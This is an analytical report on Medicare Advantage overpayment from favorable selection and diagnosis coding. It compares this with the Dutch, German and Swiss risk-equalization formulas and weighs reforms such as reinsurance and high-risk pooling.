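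A study by Teigland and colleagues included about 11,000 people who joined a private plan at 65 between 2015 and 2019. After adjustment for risk, they had cost about 13 percent less under their previous commercial insurance than people who chose traditional Medicare. A study by Pelech and colleagues covered people who had Medicaid just before they became eligible for Medicare, from 2017 to 2022. Those who joined private plans had previously cost 23 percent less, after adjustment for risk, than those who chose traditional Medicare.

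The comparable figures for people who switched later were only 4 to 9 percent in 2015 to 2019, so MedPAC considers its treatment of direct joiners cautious. Bozzi and colleagues object that the gap may not carry over into Medicare, which has different benefits and measures risk differently, and that costs before 65 may tell little about costs at 75. An earlier study by Newhouse and others supports the second concern. It found that people who chose private plans had adjusted death rates 30 percent below those of people who chose traditional Medicare in their first year of Medicare, but the rates converged over time.

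A 2025 white paper from the health data company Inovalon concluded instead that people who joined private plans had been sicker before Medicare and were at higher risk of dying. MedPAC replies that this conflicts with other research, including work by Inovalon's own researchers, which found that future plan members had risk scores 10 percent lower than people who chose traditional Medicare and were less likely to have cancer or heart problems.

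The insurers' trade association, AHIP, commissioned an analysis that criticizes a different part of the calculation. CMS's county averages include people who have Medicare's hospital coverage but not its coverage of doctors' services. These people cost less and could not join a private plan. Excluding them raises national spending per person in traditional Medicare for 2023 by about 6 percent. If MedPAC's comparison ignored this, it would understate what plan members would have cost the government and so overstate the excess payment.

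MedPAC agrees that CMS should exclude these people when it sets benchmarks, and has recommended this since 2017. MedPAC already excludes them from its own comparison for every year with complete data. For 2024 to 2026 it has to use CMS's projections, which include them. When it tested both approaches on earlier years, the results differed by no more than one percentage point, except during the pandemic in 2020 and 2021. The raw 6 percent difference also isn't adjusted for where people live or whether another insurer pays first, and CMS adjusts for both. This reply is convincing on the total overpayment, but it doesn't settle how much of that overpayment comes from selection, because MedPAC measures selection separately.

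Another possible objection is that some people join private plans because they expect large bills and want the limit on out-of-pocket spending. Their costs before joining would understate their later costs. MedPAC's method accounts for this only to the extent that the matched group's costs rise in the same way. MedPAC cites a study in which plans with lower limits did not gain members in 2022, while plans with lower premiums and more extra benefits did. That study covers choices among private plans, so it is weaker evidence about why people leave traditional Medicare.

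Plans' bids provide a rough check on both estimates. If there were no selection and no coding intensity, the 2026 bids would imply that plans expect to spend 28 percent less on care than traditional Medicare would on the same people. With MedPAC's estimates, the implied saving is 18 percent. Three recent studies that measured savings directly found 12 to 16 percent. If selection added only about 5.5 percent to payments, the implied saving would be a little over 20 percent, which is harder to reconcile with those studies. But two of the three used small, unrepresentative samples, and the third left out nursing facilities and home health care, where plans may save most.

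If Humana's estimate applied in 2026, selection would cost Medicare about $28 billion instead of $57 billion, and the total overpayment would be about $48 billion. Even this lower estimate does not suggest that the formula has solved the problem.

### Why favorable selection does not prove cherry-picking

A selection percentage of 91 doesn't show who caused the selection. Some selection would probably exist even if every plan welcomed everyone. Newhouse and colleagues point out that people with several illnesses see more doctors, so they are more likely to have one outside a plan's network. Sick people may prefer traditional Medicare for this reason, and rules against discrimination can't change that because plans need networks to bargain over prices.

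Differences in supplemental coverage within traditional Medicare can also be measured as favorable selection. A person without Medigap may skip visits to save money. That person costs less than a neighbor with the same diagnoses and full supplemental coverage, and also has more to gain from a private plan's lower charges. If that person joins a plan and the neighbor stays in traditional Medicare, MedPAC's method counts the difference in their costs as favorable selection, even though the plan may have done nothing except offer cheaper visits. The new member may then use more care than before.

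Evidence on satisfaction with care is equally ambiguous. Brown and colleagues found that good health predicted satisfaction more strongly in private plans than in traditional Medicare, and that only people in excellent health rated private plans higher. Plans may treat healthy members better on purpose, or sick people may dislike needing permission to see a specialist.

The change in who joined after 2004, the drug lists that track profitability and the alleged instructions to brokers are all evidence about what insurers intended, which the size of the gap alone can't show. But none of them shows how much of the 91 percent figure is due to insurers' choices.

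### Members with kidney failure

MedPAC found no favorable selection among people on dialysis. Those who joined private plans from 2021 to 2023 had cost 99 or 100 percent of the predicted amount in the year before they joined. Until 2021, most people already on dialysis could not join a private plan.

Medicare pays for these members differently, which probably helps explain the result. It uses a separate risk model for people on dialysis and bases payment on the state's average spending on such patients. Their costs are therefore predicted relative to one another rather than to the general population. Because they need regular treatment, their spending also depends less on how willing they are to seek care, a difference that makes some people with the same diagnoses much cheaper than others.

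Costly dialysis patients also have a strong reason to join Medicare Advantage. Among people without help from Medicaid, only 31 percent of those on dialysis have Medigap to cover traditional Medicare's charges, compared with 50 percent of other beneficiaries. Most private plans charge 20 percent for dialysis, as traditional Medicare does, but they must cap what a member pays, at no more than $9,250 in 2026. The cap is worth most to patients with the highest bills, though it may matter little to a healthy 68-year-old. This incentive would offset the usual tendency of people who need many doctors to stay in traditional Medicare.

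The finding rests on only three years of data and on members' costs just before they joined. Too few people with transplants switched for MedPAC to measure selection among them, so it assumes the result for dialysis patients holds for them too. People with kidney failure make up about 1 percent of plan members but 6 percent of payments, so even a moderate error would have a small effect on the total.

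Plans seem to have had little financial reason to seek patients with kidney failure at first. In 2018 payments for these members roughly matched their medical costs, so plans probably lost money after administrative costs. By 2023 payments exceeded medical costs by 12 percent. MedPAC projects that in 2026, even without selection, Medicare will pay about $4 billion, or 12 percent, more for these members than they would cost in traditional Medicare. Coding intensity accounts for 9 percentage points of that difference, and base rates account for the other 3.

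## The Dutch, German and Swiss formulas and the groups they still underpay

The Dutch formula uses far more information than the CMS-HCC model, including the drugs, medical equipment and physiotherapy people have received, several years of their past spending, and characteristics such as income and education. Dutch insurers would have little to gain from selection if it arose only because formulas lacked information. Germany and Switzerland have also refined their formulas, though they use less information than the Dutch one.

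### What goes into the Dutch formula

Everyone who lives or works in the Netherlands, more than 18 million people in 2025, must buy basic insurance. The law fixes the benefits, and private not-for-profit insurers compete to provide them. Insurers must accept every applicant and charge everyone in a plan the same premium, but plans can differ in their networks, deductibles and coverage of care outside the network. People can switch every January.

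The first Dutch formula, in 1993, used only age and sex. The government added drug use in 2002, diagnoses in 2004, a marker for several years of high costs in 2012 and medical equipment in 2014 (van de Ven, van Vliet and van Kleef, 2016, *How can the regulator show evidence of (no) risk selection*). Basing payments partly on past spending improves the predictions but weakens insurers' motive to control costs. The 2021 version predicts each person's spending on physical care and on mental health care, adds the two, and subtracts what the person will probably pay under the compulsory deductible of 385 euros.

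The 2016 formula's R-squared of 0.298 is more than twice V28's 0.1355 for its largest group. The populations differ, since the Dutch figure includes children and young adults, but the Dutch formula clearly captures more of the variation in spending that could be predicted in advance.

The Dutch formula still misses a lot of illness. The 2017 version identified only about 27 percent of the population as ill, according to Eijkenaar, van Vliet and van Kleef (2019), in *Risk equalization in competitive health insurance markets*. Dutch family doctors had recorded a chronic condition for 55 percent. Even if everyone the formula identified had one of those conditions, more than a third of the people it treated as healthy had one too. Many of these conditions are mild, such as eczema, but people who have them still cost more than people with no illness. The formula pays the same rate for both groups,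 which is too much for the healthy and too little for the ill.

### Testing the formula with surveys and doctors' records

Dutch researchers can measure these errors by linking people's health survey answers to their costs and payments. They group people by how healthy they felt before the year began, then calculate each group's net compensation. Insurers don't see the answers, but people know their own health and can choose a plan accordingly.

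Van de Ven and colleagues tested the 2014 formula this way. Van Kleef, van Vliet and Oskam (2023), in *Risk Adjustment in Health Insurance Markets*, tested the 2021 formula with a survey of 457,000 adults and the family doctors' records of 1.3 million patients. They weighted both samples to match the whole population.

| Formula | Group, identified before the year began | Share of population | Average gain or loss per person per year |
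|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Worst scores for physical health | 18.9% | −€670 |
| 2014 | Best scores for physical health | 19.2% | +€291 |
| 2014 | Reported a chronic condition | 31.5% | −€331 |
| 2014 | Used no care in the past 12 months | 19.5% | +€298 |
| 2021 | Doctor had recorded a chronic condition | 55% | −€74 |
| 2021 | Doctor had recorded no chronic condition | 45% | +€91 |
| 2021 | Doctor had recorded no condition of any kind | 11% | +€167 |

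The formula removes most of the problem. Without it, insurers would have lost about 2,700 euros on each person in the worst physical health, four times their actual loss. They would have gained 1,847 euros on each person with nothing in the doctor's records, compared with 167 euros under the 2021 formula.

The loss on people with chronic conditions looks much smaller in 2021 than in 2014, but the two tests defined the group differently, and the doctors' records include far more mild illness. Self-rated health gives a fairer comparison over time. The gap in profit between people who reported good health and those who did not shrank by a fifth, from 699 euros a year under the 2016 formula to 556 euros under the 2021 one. Because 74 percent of adults reported good health, the 2021 gap implies that insurers were overpaid about 145 euros for each of them and underpaid about 410 euros for each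 of the others. An insurer that attracted 100,000 more people in good health would gain about 14.5 million euros a year, before the cost of attracting them. The survey excluded people in long-term care institutions, so it doesn't show how well the formula pays for them.

A formula based on the previous year's information also pays late for new illness. Oskam, van Kleef and van Vliet (2025), in *Does Health-Based Prospective Risk Adjustment Adequately Compensate for Individuals*, followed people whose doctors first recorded a chronic disease in 2017. Insurers were substantially underpaid for every group that year, including people with diabetes, heart disease and cancer. Payments then rose, but often not enough to cover the costs. Insurers could not have avoided much of the first-year loss, but they can foresee the later losses.

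The government can't add self-rated health directly to the formula, because it would need an answer from every resident. Withagen-Koster, van Kleef and Eijkenaar (2020) showed in *Incorporating self-reported health measures in risk equalization through constrained regression* that it could instead use answers from a sample of residents to adjust the amounts attached to the existing variables, which would move money toward the chronically ill.

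### Germany's reforms of 2021

About 90 percent of Germans belong to public insurers called sickness funds. From 2009 the payment formula gave the funds more for members with certain diseases, but it counted only 50 to 80 diseases. A law passed in 2020 extended it to the full range of diseases from 2021. The law also added regional characteristics and a pool that repays funds 80 percent of a member's costs above 100,000 euros a year.

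The regulator's scientific advisers found that counting all diseases in the new formula had clearly reduced both the overpayment for healthy people and the underpayment for people whose illnesses had not counted before (Drösler, Greiner and colleagues, 2025, *Gutachten zu den Wirkungen des Risikostrukturausgleichs im korrigierten Jahresausgleich 2021*).

But the same law removed the extra payment for people with a recognized reduced capacity to work, usually because of illness or disability. The formula covered their average costs in full with that payment, but covers only 88.7 percent without it. This leaves an average loss of 1,153 euros a year per member, which implies that these members cost about 10,200 euros each. Funds already have this status on file and can't easily manipulate it, so the usual objections to including a variable in a formula don't apply. The German health economics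 association, dggö (2019), opposed the removal before it took effect, and the advisers want the payment restored.

The reform also tried to limit manipulation by the funds, which report the diagnoses that determine their payments. The regulator now drops disease groups from the calculation if the number of members recorded in them has grown suspiciously fast. This shifts money from payments for illness to payments for age, sex and region. Drösler and colleagues found that the groups that lose money tend to be sicker and relatively easy for funds to identify. They could not establish that the rule reduces manipulation, and recommended abolishing it. In 2025 the German government said it was examining their report (Bundesregierung 2025).

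The regional payments have worked better. In an earlier report, the advisers (the Wissenschaftlicher Beirat) found that regional underpayment gave funds a financial reason to avoid people from expensive regions. The German audit with fictitious applicants had suggested that funds did avoid them. The advisers' 2025 evaluation found that the new payments had greatly narrowed the regional gaps. But even a complete correction for regional costs would have left about three quarters of the error in payments between funds.

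### Switzerland's slower refinement

Swiss residents must also buy basic insurance from competing insurers. They can choose a deductible of 300 to 2,500 francs a year and a plan with free or restricted choice of doctor. The formula redistributes money among insurers within each of the 26 cantons according to their members' age, sex, hospital use in the previous year and, since 2020, the groups of drugs they take.

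Each drug group covers all the medicines for one particularly expensive illness, and an insurer receives more for members who take them. The insurer therefore receives the same payment for someone with a costly illness who takes none of these medicines and stays out of hospital as for a healthy person of the same age and sex. After a review by the consultancy Polynomics (2025) and a partner institute, the Swiss government, the Bundesrat, proposed removing six groups and adding eight, according to Kanton Zürich (2026). The government plans to bring the revised rules into force on January 1, 2028.

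Even a good formula depends on accurate records. In September 2025 GE KVG, the body that runs the Swiss scheme, recalculated the payments for 2022 because of faults in the data. The correction moved 9.4 million francs between insurers, and GE KVG expects to recalculate 2023 and 2024 as well.

Most formulas also cover only medical claims. *Should administrative costs in health insurance be included in the risk-equalization* compared individual insurers in five countries, including these three, and found that insurers with sicker members had higher administrative costs. An insurer could therefore lose money on a sick member even if the formula predicted the medical bills exactly.

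### Signs that insurers act on the difference

The best Dutch evidence that profitable and unprofitable people sort themselves among insurers comes from about 500,000 people who changed insurer on January 1, 2009. Like MedPAC, van de Ven and colleagues used what people cost in the year before they joined an insurer, and they also used what others cost in the year after they left it, so that good management would not look like selection.

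Selection was significant at most of the 25 insurers. At one, the people who joined had cost 201 euros less than predicted, while the people who left went on to cost 192 euros more. The gap between the two groups was a quarter of the average spending of 1,570 euros.

The study doesn't show that this insurer tried to select anyone, because van de Ven and colleagues also count unintended effects and members' own choices as selection.

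When van de Ven and colleagues wrote, Dutch insurers could give groups such as employers or sports clubs discounts of up to 10 percent, and about two thirds of the population had bought insurance through a group. Insurers had to accept everyone, but groups could reject applicants, so an insurer could select low-risk members by offering its best price to a group that admitted only healthy people.

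Insurers can also get around the rules through supplementary insurance, for example for extra dental care. Dutch and Swiss insurers may ask about applicants' health before selling it, and may refuse them or charge them more. Dutch law separates supplementary from basic insurance, but 99 percent of people with supplementary insurance buy both from the same insurer, according to *Scope and Incentives for Risk Selection in Health Insurance Markets*. Refusing to sell someone the extra coverage is therefore an effective way to avoid providing their basic insurance too. German sickness funds have less opportunity to do this because only private insurers can sell supplementary plans.

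Van Kleef and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Stolper, Boonen and Schut, which found that Dutch insurers with several brands used their secondary brands to target profitable groups and people who shop on price. This is evidence that these insurers intend to select profitable members, though they would have reason to offer price-conscious buyers a cheap brand even under a perfect formula.

The evidence on poor service is thinner. An insurer could use past claims to decide whose calls to answer quickly, and van de Ven and colleagues suggest that regulators pose as healthy and sick customers to check. The German audit did something similar, but it did not test whether funds treated sick members worse.

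Overt selection seems to be uncommon. The German advisers say only that they cannot rule out that funds act on their incentive to avoid people with reduced working capacity. In the Netherlands, Oskam and colleagues found no general surge in switching around the time of a diagnosis. People who already had diabetes, heart disease, lung disease or cancer had 10 to 19 percent lower odds of switching insurer than the comparison group. In Medicare Advantage, by contrast, serious illness makes people more likely to leave. But the Dutch data don't record moves between one insurer's plans, so they could miss some sorting.

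Van de Ven and colleagues reply that nobody can prove the absence of selection, since insurers' attempts to select may cancel out. This is correct, but it also means that a similar mix of members across insurers can't count as evidence for selection. They suggest watching whether insurers advertise that they have contracted the best doctors for particular chronic diseases. A lack of such advertising would suggest selection, but chronically ill people switch insurers less often, so even a fully compensated insurer might gain little from advertising to them.

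### Competition without a public fallback

Everyone in the Netherlands and Switzerland must have insurance from one of the competing insurers, so when an insurer loses a costly member, the cost passes to a competitor rather than to a public plan like traditional Medicare.

Suppose two groups of equal size have the same risk scores, but their members cost $9,000 and $15,000 on average. If two competing insurers each cover one group, a formula fitted on everyone pays $12,000 per person. One insurer gains $3,000 per member, the other loses $3,000, and total payments match total costs. If the costlier group is instead in traditional Medicare and the other is in a private plan, a formula fitted only on the costlier group pays the plan $15,000 per member, $6,000 more than its members cost on average.

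Selection in the closed market therefore produces nothing close to the $57 billion that MedPAC attributes to it in the United States. The closed market also makes the errors easier to measure, because the Dutch government has cost records for nearly everyone. Researchers can calculate directly what insurers gain or lose on a group, whereas MedPAC has to estimate what plan members would have cost elsewhere.

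In these countries, selection does harm through premiums and care. An insurer with costlier members has to charge more. If all insurers skimp on the services that unprofitable patients need, those patients have no public plan with an open choice of doctors to switch to.

Germany is a partial exception. Civil servants, the self-employed and employees with high incomes can leave the sickness funds for private insurers, which charge according to risk. This gives healthy people in these groups a reason to leave and sick people a reason to stay. *Unravelling risk selection in Spanish general government employee mutual funds* cites a study of German households from 2000 to 2007 that found this selection. The sickness funds absorb costs for these groups much as traditional Medicare does, and no formula compensates them because private insurers are outside the equalization scheme.

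## More data and reinsurance, and what each costs

The Netherlands and Germany made their payments more accurate by using more information about each member, and Germany also repays sickness funds for part of very high costs. Both methods weaken an insurer's motive to select low-risk members, but they also tie its income to things it controls, such as the diagnoses it reports and the money it spends. This can weaken its motive to save money or reward it for keeping fuller records.

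### Fit, power and balance

In *Tradeoffs in the Design of Health Plan Payment Systems*, Geruso and McGuire (2014) evaluate payment systems on fit, power and balance. Fit is the R-squared of the whole payment, including any repayment of actual costs. Power is the share of an extra dollar of cost that the plan bears. If a plan spends $100 less on care and its payments fall by $38, power is 0.62. Balance means that power is about the same for every service. If a plan recovers most of its spending on lung disease but almost none of its spending on joints, it has a reason to be generous with lung care and strict with joint care, even if its membership never changes.

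The trade-off is easiest to see if a government repays a fixed share of every member's cost and reduces the risk-adjusted payment by the same share. If the plan bears a share λ of each cost, and the formula alone has an R-squared of R², then

power = λ

fit = 1 − λ²(1 − R²)

Reimbursing plans for a tenth of every bill would raise V28's R² for its largest group from 0.1355 to 0.30, but would shrink the plans' foreseeable profits and losses by only a tenth.

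A formula that uses diagnoses pays for a person's illness and not for the treatment, but it still falls short of full power because a diagnosis reaches it only through a visit or a hospital stay. Geruso and McGuire note that a single visit recording diabetes without complications raised a plan's yearly Medicare payment by about $1,500. To measure the effect, they took the 2008 and 2009 claims of 2 million adults under 65 with employer insurance and randomly deleted a tenth of the hospital stays or a tenth of the days of outpatient care. They then recalculated each person's costs and payments without the diagnoses on the deleted claims.

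| Payment method | Fit | Power, hospital stays | Power, outpatient care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-year diagnoses | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Previous-year diagnoses | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Reinsurance only | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Same-year diagnoses and reinsurance | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Previous-year diagnoses and reinsurance | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The reinsurance is the marketplaces' temporary program from 2014 to 2016, which repaid 80 percent of a member's costs between $60,000 and $250,000. The figures for previous-year diagnoses assume that everyone stays in the same plan. When a member leaves, the next insurer receives the payment for last year's diagnoses, so power is higher where people switch often. The assumption is reasonable for Medicare Advantage, where most members stay from one year to the next.

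Reinsurance alone did better on fit, power and balance than the marketplaces' permanent system, which bases payments on same-year diagnoses. Under that system, insurers recovered 88 cents of each dollar of outpatient spending on lung disease but 9 cents of each dollar of hospital spending on muscle and joint conditions. Compared with reinsurance, the loss from such imbalance was about three times as large for hospital care and five times as large for outpatient care.

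The result for fit is weaker evidence against risk adjustment than it looks. The most expensive 1 percent of people accounted for 85.4 percent of the variation in costs, and the reinsurance paid out for about 1 percent of members. Much of the reinsurance's fit therefore comes from repaying bills nobody could have foreseen. Geruso and McGuire themselves say fit may be the wrong target. They also note that more power isn't always better, since a plan that keeps every dollar it saves gains from withholding needed care as well as from avoiding waste.

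### How plans record more diagnoses

Traditional Medicare pays doctors mostly by procedure, so they have little reason to list every diagnosis, while a plan has a strong reason because each added diagnosis can raise its payment. In an example from MedPAC, a plan would have received $8,010 in 2022 for an 80-year-old man with diabetes, and $11,630 if it had also recorded vascular disease. The 20 conditions that plans report most often each add about $3,400 a year on average.

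Plans find diagnoses by sending staff to members' homes for health risk assessments and by searching medical charts for conditions that doctors left off their claims. Some also pay doctors to confirm diagnoses that the plan has suggested. Geruso and Layton (2020) used county-level data to measure the effect on risk scores, which rose about 6 percent faster in the first year after people joined a private plan than in traditional Medicare, and about 2 percent faster in the second year.

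A study of doctors who joined practices owned by large companies supports the same conclusion. Their Medicare Advantage patients' risk scores were 25 percent higher two years after the doctor joined and 35 percent higher after five years. The patients' use of care and their prescription-based risk scores did not rise, as both probably would have if their health had worsened.

Another study used laboratory tests and medical records to compare people of similar age and sex. It found that diabetes was more common in private plans than in traditional Medicare, but obesity and chronic kidney disease were not. Separate research found that, in the data that set payments, plans reported obesity 96 percent more often and one stage of kidney disease 56 percent more often.

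MedPAC estimates coding intensity by comparing plan members' risk scores with those of people in traditional Medicare of the same age, sex, Medicaid status and institutional status, and it attributes any difference to coding. If plan members are healthier than the people they are matched with, this method understates coding intensity. By this method, plan members' scores were 14 percent higher in 2024 than they would have been in traditional Medicare, and MedPAC projects that they will be 10 percent higher in 2026.

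CMS's 5.9 percent cut removes more than half of that excess. It lowers a score of 1.10 to 1.035, which leaves roughly the 4 percent excess behind MedPAC's $22 billion projection. A full correction would take a 9.3 percent cut. For years CMS could have cut by more than the legal minimum, but it has not done so since at least 2014.

The uniform cut also affects plans unequally. In 2024, about half of insurers, covering 16 percent of members, recorded so few extra diagnoses that they lost more from the cut than they gained from coding. Among the ten largest insurers, coding intensity ranged from about 8 percent below traditional Medicare to about 20 percent above it.

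### What CMS removed when it introduced V28

CMS phased in V28 from 2024 to 2026, partly to reduce the reward for coding. It stopped paying for some diagnoses, such as angina, that private plans recorded much more often than traditional Medicare did. In the fifth of contracts that coded most intensively, angina appeared 2.5 times as often as in traditional Medicare. CMS also set one payment amount for all three diabetes categories, because plans reported diabetes with complications far more often than traditional Medicare did, and diabetes without complications less often.

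MedPAC calculates that if V28 had applied in full in 2024, coding intensity would have been about 9 percent, compared with about 18 percent under the previous version. It would have fallen by 23 percentage points for insurers whose coding intensity had been above 25 percent, and by less than 2 points for those slightly below traditional Medicare. The effect also varied among similar insurers. Three that had coding intensity between 14.5 and 14.9 percent under the old version would have had 0.5, 8.6 and 11.8 percent under V28. MedPAC's projection for 2026 does not account for any new ways that plans may find to raise scores under V28.

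Removing detail from a payment formula can make selection more profitable. Suppose that among 100 people with diabetes, 70 have no complications and each cost $1,000 more than people without the disease, while the other 30 have complications and each cost $3,000 more. Separate payments for the two groups would match their costs, but a plan could collect $2,000 more by relabeling a mild case as a complicated one. Paying the average of $1,600 for everyone with diabetes removes that incentive, but it overpays by $600 for each mild case and underpays by $1,400 for each complicated one, so a plan gains by avoiding people with complications.

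The final payment rules for 2027 restrict coding a little further. CMS will stop counting diagnoses from unlinked chart reviews, those that a plan has not tied to a particular visit or stay. It makes an exception for people who switch Medicare Advantage insurers, presumably because the new insurer has no record of visits that the old one paid for. CMS (2026) announced in April that the same exclusion applies to payments for drug coverage. Diagnoses from audio-only visits will not count either, according to HFMA, an association for health care finance managers.

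In the Brookings letter, Matthew Fiedler notes that chart reviews and health risk assessments produced about half of the difference in coding intensity in 2023. The new rule covers only part of that, since health risk assessments and linked chart reviews still count. Fiedler expects that if CMS excluded all of these sources, plans would look for the same diagnoses elsewhere, for example by paying doctors to put more of them on claims or encouraging extra visits. This could waste as much money as the chart reviews do. He also cites evidence that diagnoses from chart reviews and health risk assessments contain some real information about health. Where they do, excluding them makes a plan with sicker members look more like a plan with healthy ones.

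In 2016, MedPAC proposed that CMS ignore health risk assessments and use two years of diagnoses, so that a chronic condition would still count if a doctor failed to record it in one year. CMS would then cut scores by enough to remove any remaining difference in coding.

CMS's decision to keep V28's old dollar amounts changes payment by 2.2 percentage points, according to HFMA. Payments will rise by 2.48 percent in 2027, or more than $13 billion, instead of the 0.09 percent CMS first proposed (American Hospital Association, 2026). The Becker's article *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027* reports that the proposal drew nearly 47,000 comments, a record. CMS said it wanted to give plans more time to adjust to V28, and HFMA notes that CMS could still update the amounts in 2028 or later.

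Until then, the old amounts may make some diagnoses more profitable and others less so, as Carey found in drug plans.

### Which members coding makes profitable

Coding changes which members a plan prefers. If a light user costs $6,000 and brings a payment of $12,000 before CMS's 5.9 percent cut, the plan earns $5,292. If the plan finds one more condition, worth $3,400 before the cut, it earns $8,491. A member with mild illnesses that staff can find and record is therefore more attractive than one with nothing to find, even though both need the same amount of care.

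The payments for each condition add to this effect. When doctors in traditional Medicare fail to record an illness, the regression attributes its cost to other characteristics in the formula, which makes the payments for those characteristics too high for a plan that records everything. If the unrecorded cases are mainly mild, the payment for the diagnosis also reflects mainly severe cases, so a plan that records the mild ones is paid for each as if it were severe.

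A plan profits from searching a member's charts only if the member stays for the following year, so it has a reason to keep members whose charts it has already searched.

Coding can also outweigh quality when plans compete for members. In a MedPAC example, a plan with the top rating of five stars receives a monthly rebate of $49 per member, while a rival with three and a half stars and identical members receives $52 because it records more diagnoses.

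### Paying for the use of care instead of diagnoses

In 2024 Abe Sutton and Gabriel Drapos proposed that Medicare stop relying on diagnoses and infer a member's risk from the care the member uses. Someone who saw a cardiologist often and had several heart scans would then have a high risk score even if no one had recorded heart disease. In November 2025 CMS asked for comments on ways to reform risk adjustment, including this one, and on possible uses of artificial intelligence.

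Fiedler's main objection in the Brookings letter is that Medicare would pay plans for delivering the services that signal risk. He argues that the formula would need to count many such services to predict costs nearly as well as diagnoses do, and that a plan could raise its payments by providing more of any of them. Suppose a certain heart scan costs $400, and people who have it cost $2,500 more the next year than otherwise similar people. A formula that counted scans would pay about $2,500 more for each person scanned, so a plan would earn about $2,100 by scanning a member who didn't need it, and power for that service would be far below zero.

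The same incentive would discourage plans from refusing useful care, but it would also encourage them to provide care that isn't useful. Fiedler accepts that the present system also wastes effort, though he argues that searching charts for diagnoses mostly doesn't change patients' treatment. His judgment is tentative, because there has been little research on how a system based only on use would work. A machine-learning formula that relied on records of care would have the same problem, because better predictions don't stop a plan from ordering services that raise the score.

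Fiedler sees more promise in adding to the existing formula a few services that doctors are unlikely to provide without good reason. The marketplace formula already counts some prescription drugs in this way, which has modestly improved its predictions.

CMS has not adopted inferred risk. It issued its final rule for 2027 on April 2, 2026, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. A summary by the legal publisher Mondaq still lists risk adjustment among the subjects on which CMS requested information. When CMS set the payment rates four days later, it repeated three principles for later reform, which the industry association RISE reports as simplicity, fair competition between plans, and payments that reflect members' true risk instead of coding.

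### Fitting the formula on plans' own records

CMS is also considering whether to estimate the formula from the records of visits and treatments that private plans send it. Payments would then reflect the way plans record diagnoses. Fiedler doubts that this would eliminate the coding problem, because plans would still record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare does, and people with more diagnoses would still have higher predicted costs.

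Suppose 100 people in traditional Medicare and 100 in private plans are equally healthy and cost an average of $10,000. In each group, 50 people are well and cost $6,000 each, and the other 50 have the same illness. Traditional Medicare records the illness for 30 of those 50, while plans record it for all 50. Medicare sets the base rate by dividing average spending in traditional Medicare by the average risk score there.

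| Cost of the 50 people who are ill | Overpayment if CMS fits the formula on traditional Medicare | Overpayment if CMS fits it on plans' records |
|---|---|---|
| All cost $14,000 | 11% | 19% |
| The 30 recorded in both cost $18,000, the other 20 cost $8,000 | 23% | 19% |

When the formula is fitted on plans' records, it correctly predicts $14,000 for a person with a recorded illness and $6,000 for anyone else. But in traditional Medicare, where 20 of the sick people have no recorded illness, it predicts an average of only $8,400 per person, while the actual average is $10,000. The base rate rises by 19 percent to make up the difference, and plans receive the increase. Fiedler argues that whether fitting the formula on plans' records makes the overpayment larger or smaller depends on how ill the people are whose illnesses only the plans record.

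The law requires the minimum cut of 5.9 percent only until CMS bases risk adjustment on plans' own data about diagnoses, costs and use. Switching to those data could end the requirement, and Fiedler thinks it could make it harder for CMS to apply a large enough cut in its place. He is also unsure whether the new formula would reduce selection.

### What reinsurance does to the hundred members

Reinsurance is based on what a member actually costs, so it doesn't depend on anyone recording the right diagnosis. In the earlier example, Medicare pays $12,000 for each of 100 members, of whom 80 light users cost $6,000 each and 20 heavy users cost $36,000 each. If Medicare also repays 60 percent of each member's cost above $20,000, it pays an extra $9,600 for each heavy user, or $192,000 in all, which it recovers by cutting the payment for every member by $1,920.

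| | Without reinsurance | With reinsurance |
|---|---|---|
| Payment before any repayment | $12,000 | $10,080 |
| Profit on a light user | +$6,000 | +$4,080 |
| Profit on a heavy user | −$24,000 | −$16,320 |
| Profit per member with 90 light users in every 100 | +$3,000 | +$2,040 |
| Share of a saving above $20,000 that the plan keeps | 100% | 40% |

Reinsurance cuts both the gain from attracting light users and the loss on each heavy user by about a third, but it also gives the plan less reason to look after heavy users efficiently. Suppose a plan can pay a nurse $5,000 a year to visit a heavy user at home and prevent a $10,000 hospital stay. Without reinsurance, the plan gains $5,000. With it, the plan keeps only $4,000 of the hospital saving, so it loses $1,000 unless the reinsurance also covers part of the nurse's pay.

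In this example, reinsurance is no better than repaying plans the same share of every bill. If Medicare repaid 32 percent of each bill, profits and losses would shrink by exactly as much as under reinsurance, and plans would bear 68 cents of each extra dollar of spending. Under reinsurance, they bear 64 cents if everyone's costs rise by the same percentage. Reinsurance did much better in Geruso and McGuire's simulation because real costs are far more concentrated, with a few people having very large bills.

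Reinsurance also spends money on unexpected accidents, which give a plan no reason to avoid anyone.

### Repaying costs for people whom insurers expect to lose money on

A government can target the money better by having insurers identify, before the year begins, the members they are likely to lose money on. Withagen-Koster, van Kleef and Eijkenaar (2024), in *High-risk pooling for mitigating risk selection incentives in health insurance markets*, simulated this for the 2016 Dutch payment formula. They used 2012 health survey answers from about 384,000 adults, linked to the same people's costs in 2013. They trained a random forest on 70 percent of the sample to predict how far each person's cost would exceed the payment. They then applied it to the other 30 percent and put the people with the highest predicted losses into a pool.

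For people in the pool, the insurer would get back everything it lost above a threshold. The researchers set that threshold so that the pool as a whole broke even. An equal cut in payments for everyone outside the pool would cover the cost.

Putting 1 percent of people in the pool cut average profits and losses by 16 percent across five groups: people with no chronic condition, and people who had ever had diabetes, a stroke, a heart attack or cancer. Power fell by only 1.5 percentage points. Putting 5 percent in the pool cut average profits and losses by 43 percent and power by 4.4 points. The gap in annual profit between people who reported good health and those who did not shrank from 530 to 320 euros.

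The pool helps only the people the prediction selects. With 1 percent of people in the pool, the loss on those who had ever had cancer fell by 44 percent, but the loss on those with migraine hardly changed. People who had ever had diabetes were already slightly profitable and became more so. The calculation assumes that behavior doesn't change, so it measures insurers' incentive to spend more on pooled members, not how much more they would spend. Insurers would have to collect the survey answers, and the scheme would work less well if healthy people were more likely to respond.

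The money could also come from insurers' largest gains. McGuire and colleagues found that insurers can be heavily overpaid for people who have a costly diagnosis on record but turn out to need little care. Withagen-Koster and colleagues describe the McGuire team's idea that insurers pay back part of these gains at the end of the year. This would reduce the reward for finding cheap patients among the sick, which Brown and colleagues identified as a weakness of paying by diagnosis. It would also reduce the reward for treating them cheaply.

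McGuire, Schillo and van Kleef (2020) studied reinsurance and repayments of this kind for Germany, the Netherlands and the US marketplaces. The Brookings letter cites their work and Geruso and McGuire's as evidence that the gain in matching payments to costs may be large compared with the harm to cost control.

### The marketplaces' pool and a version for Medicare

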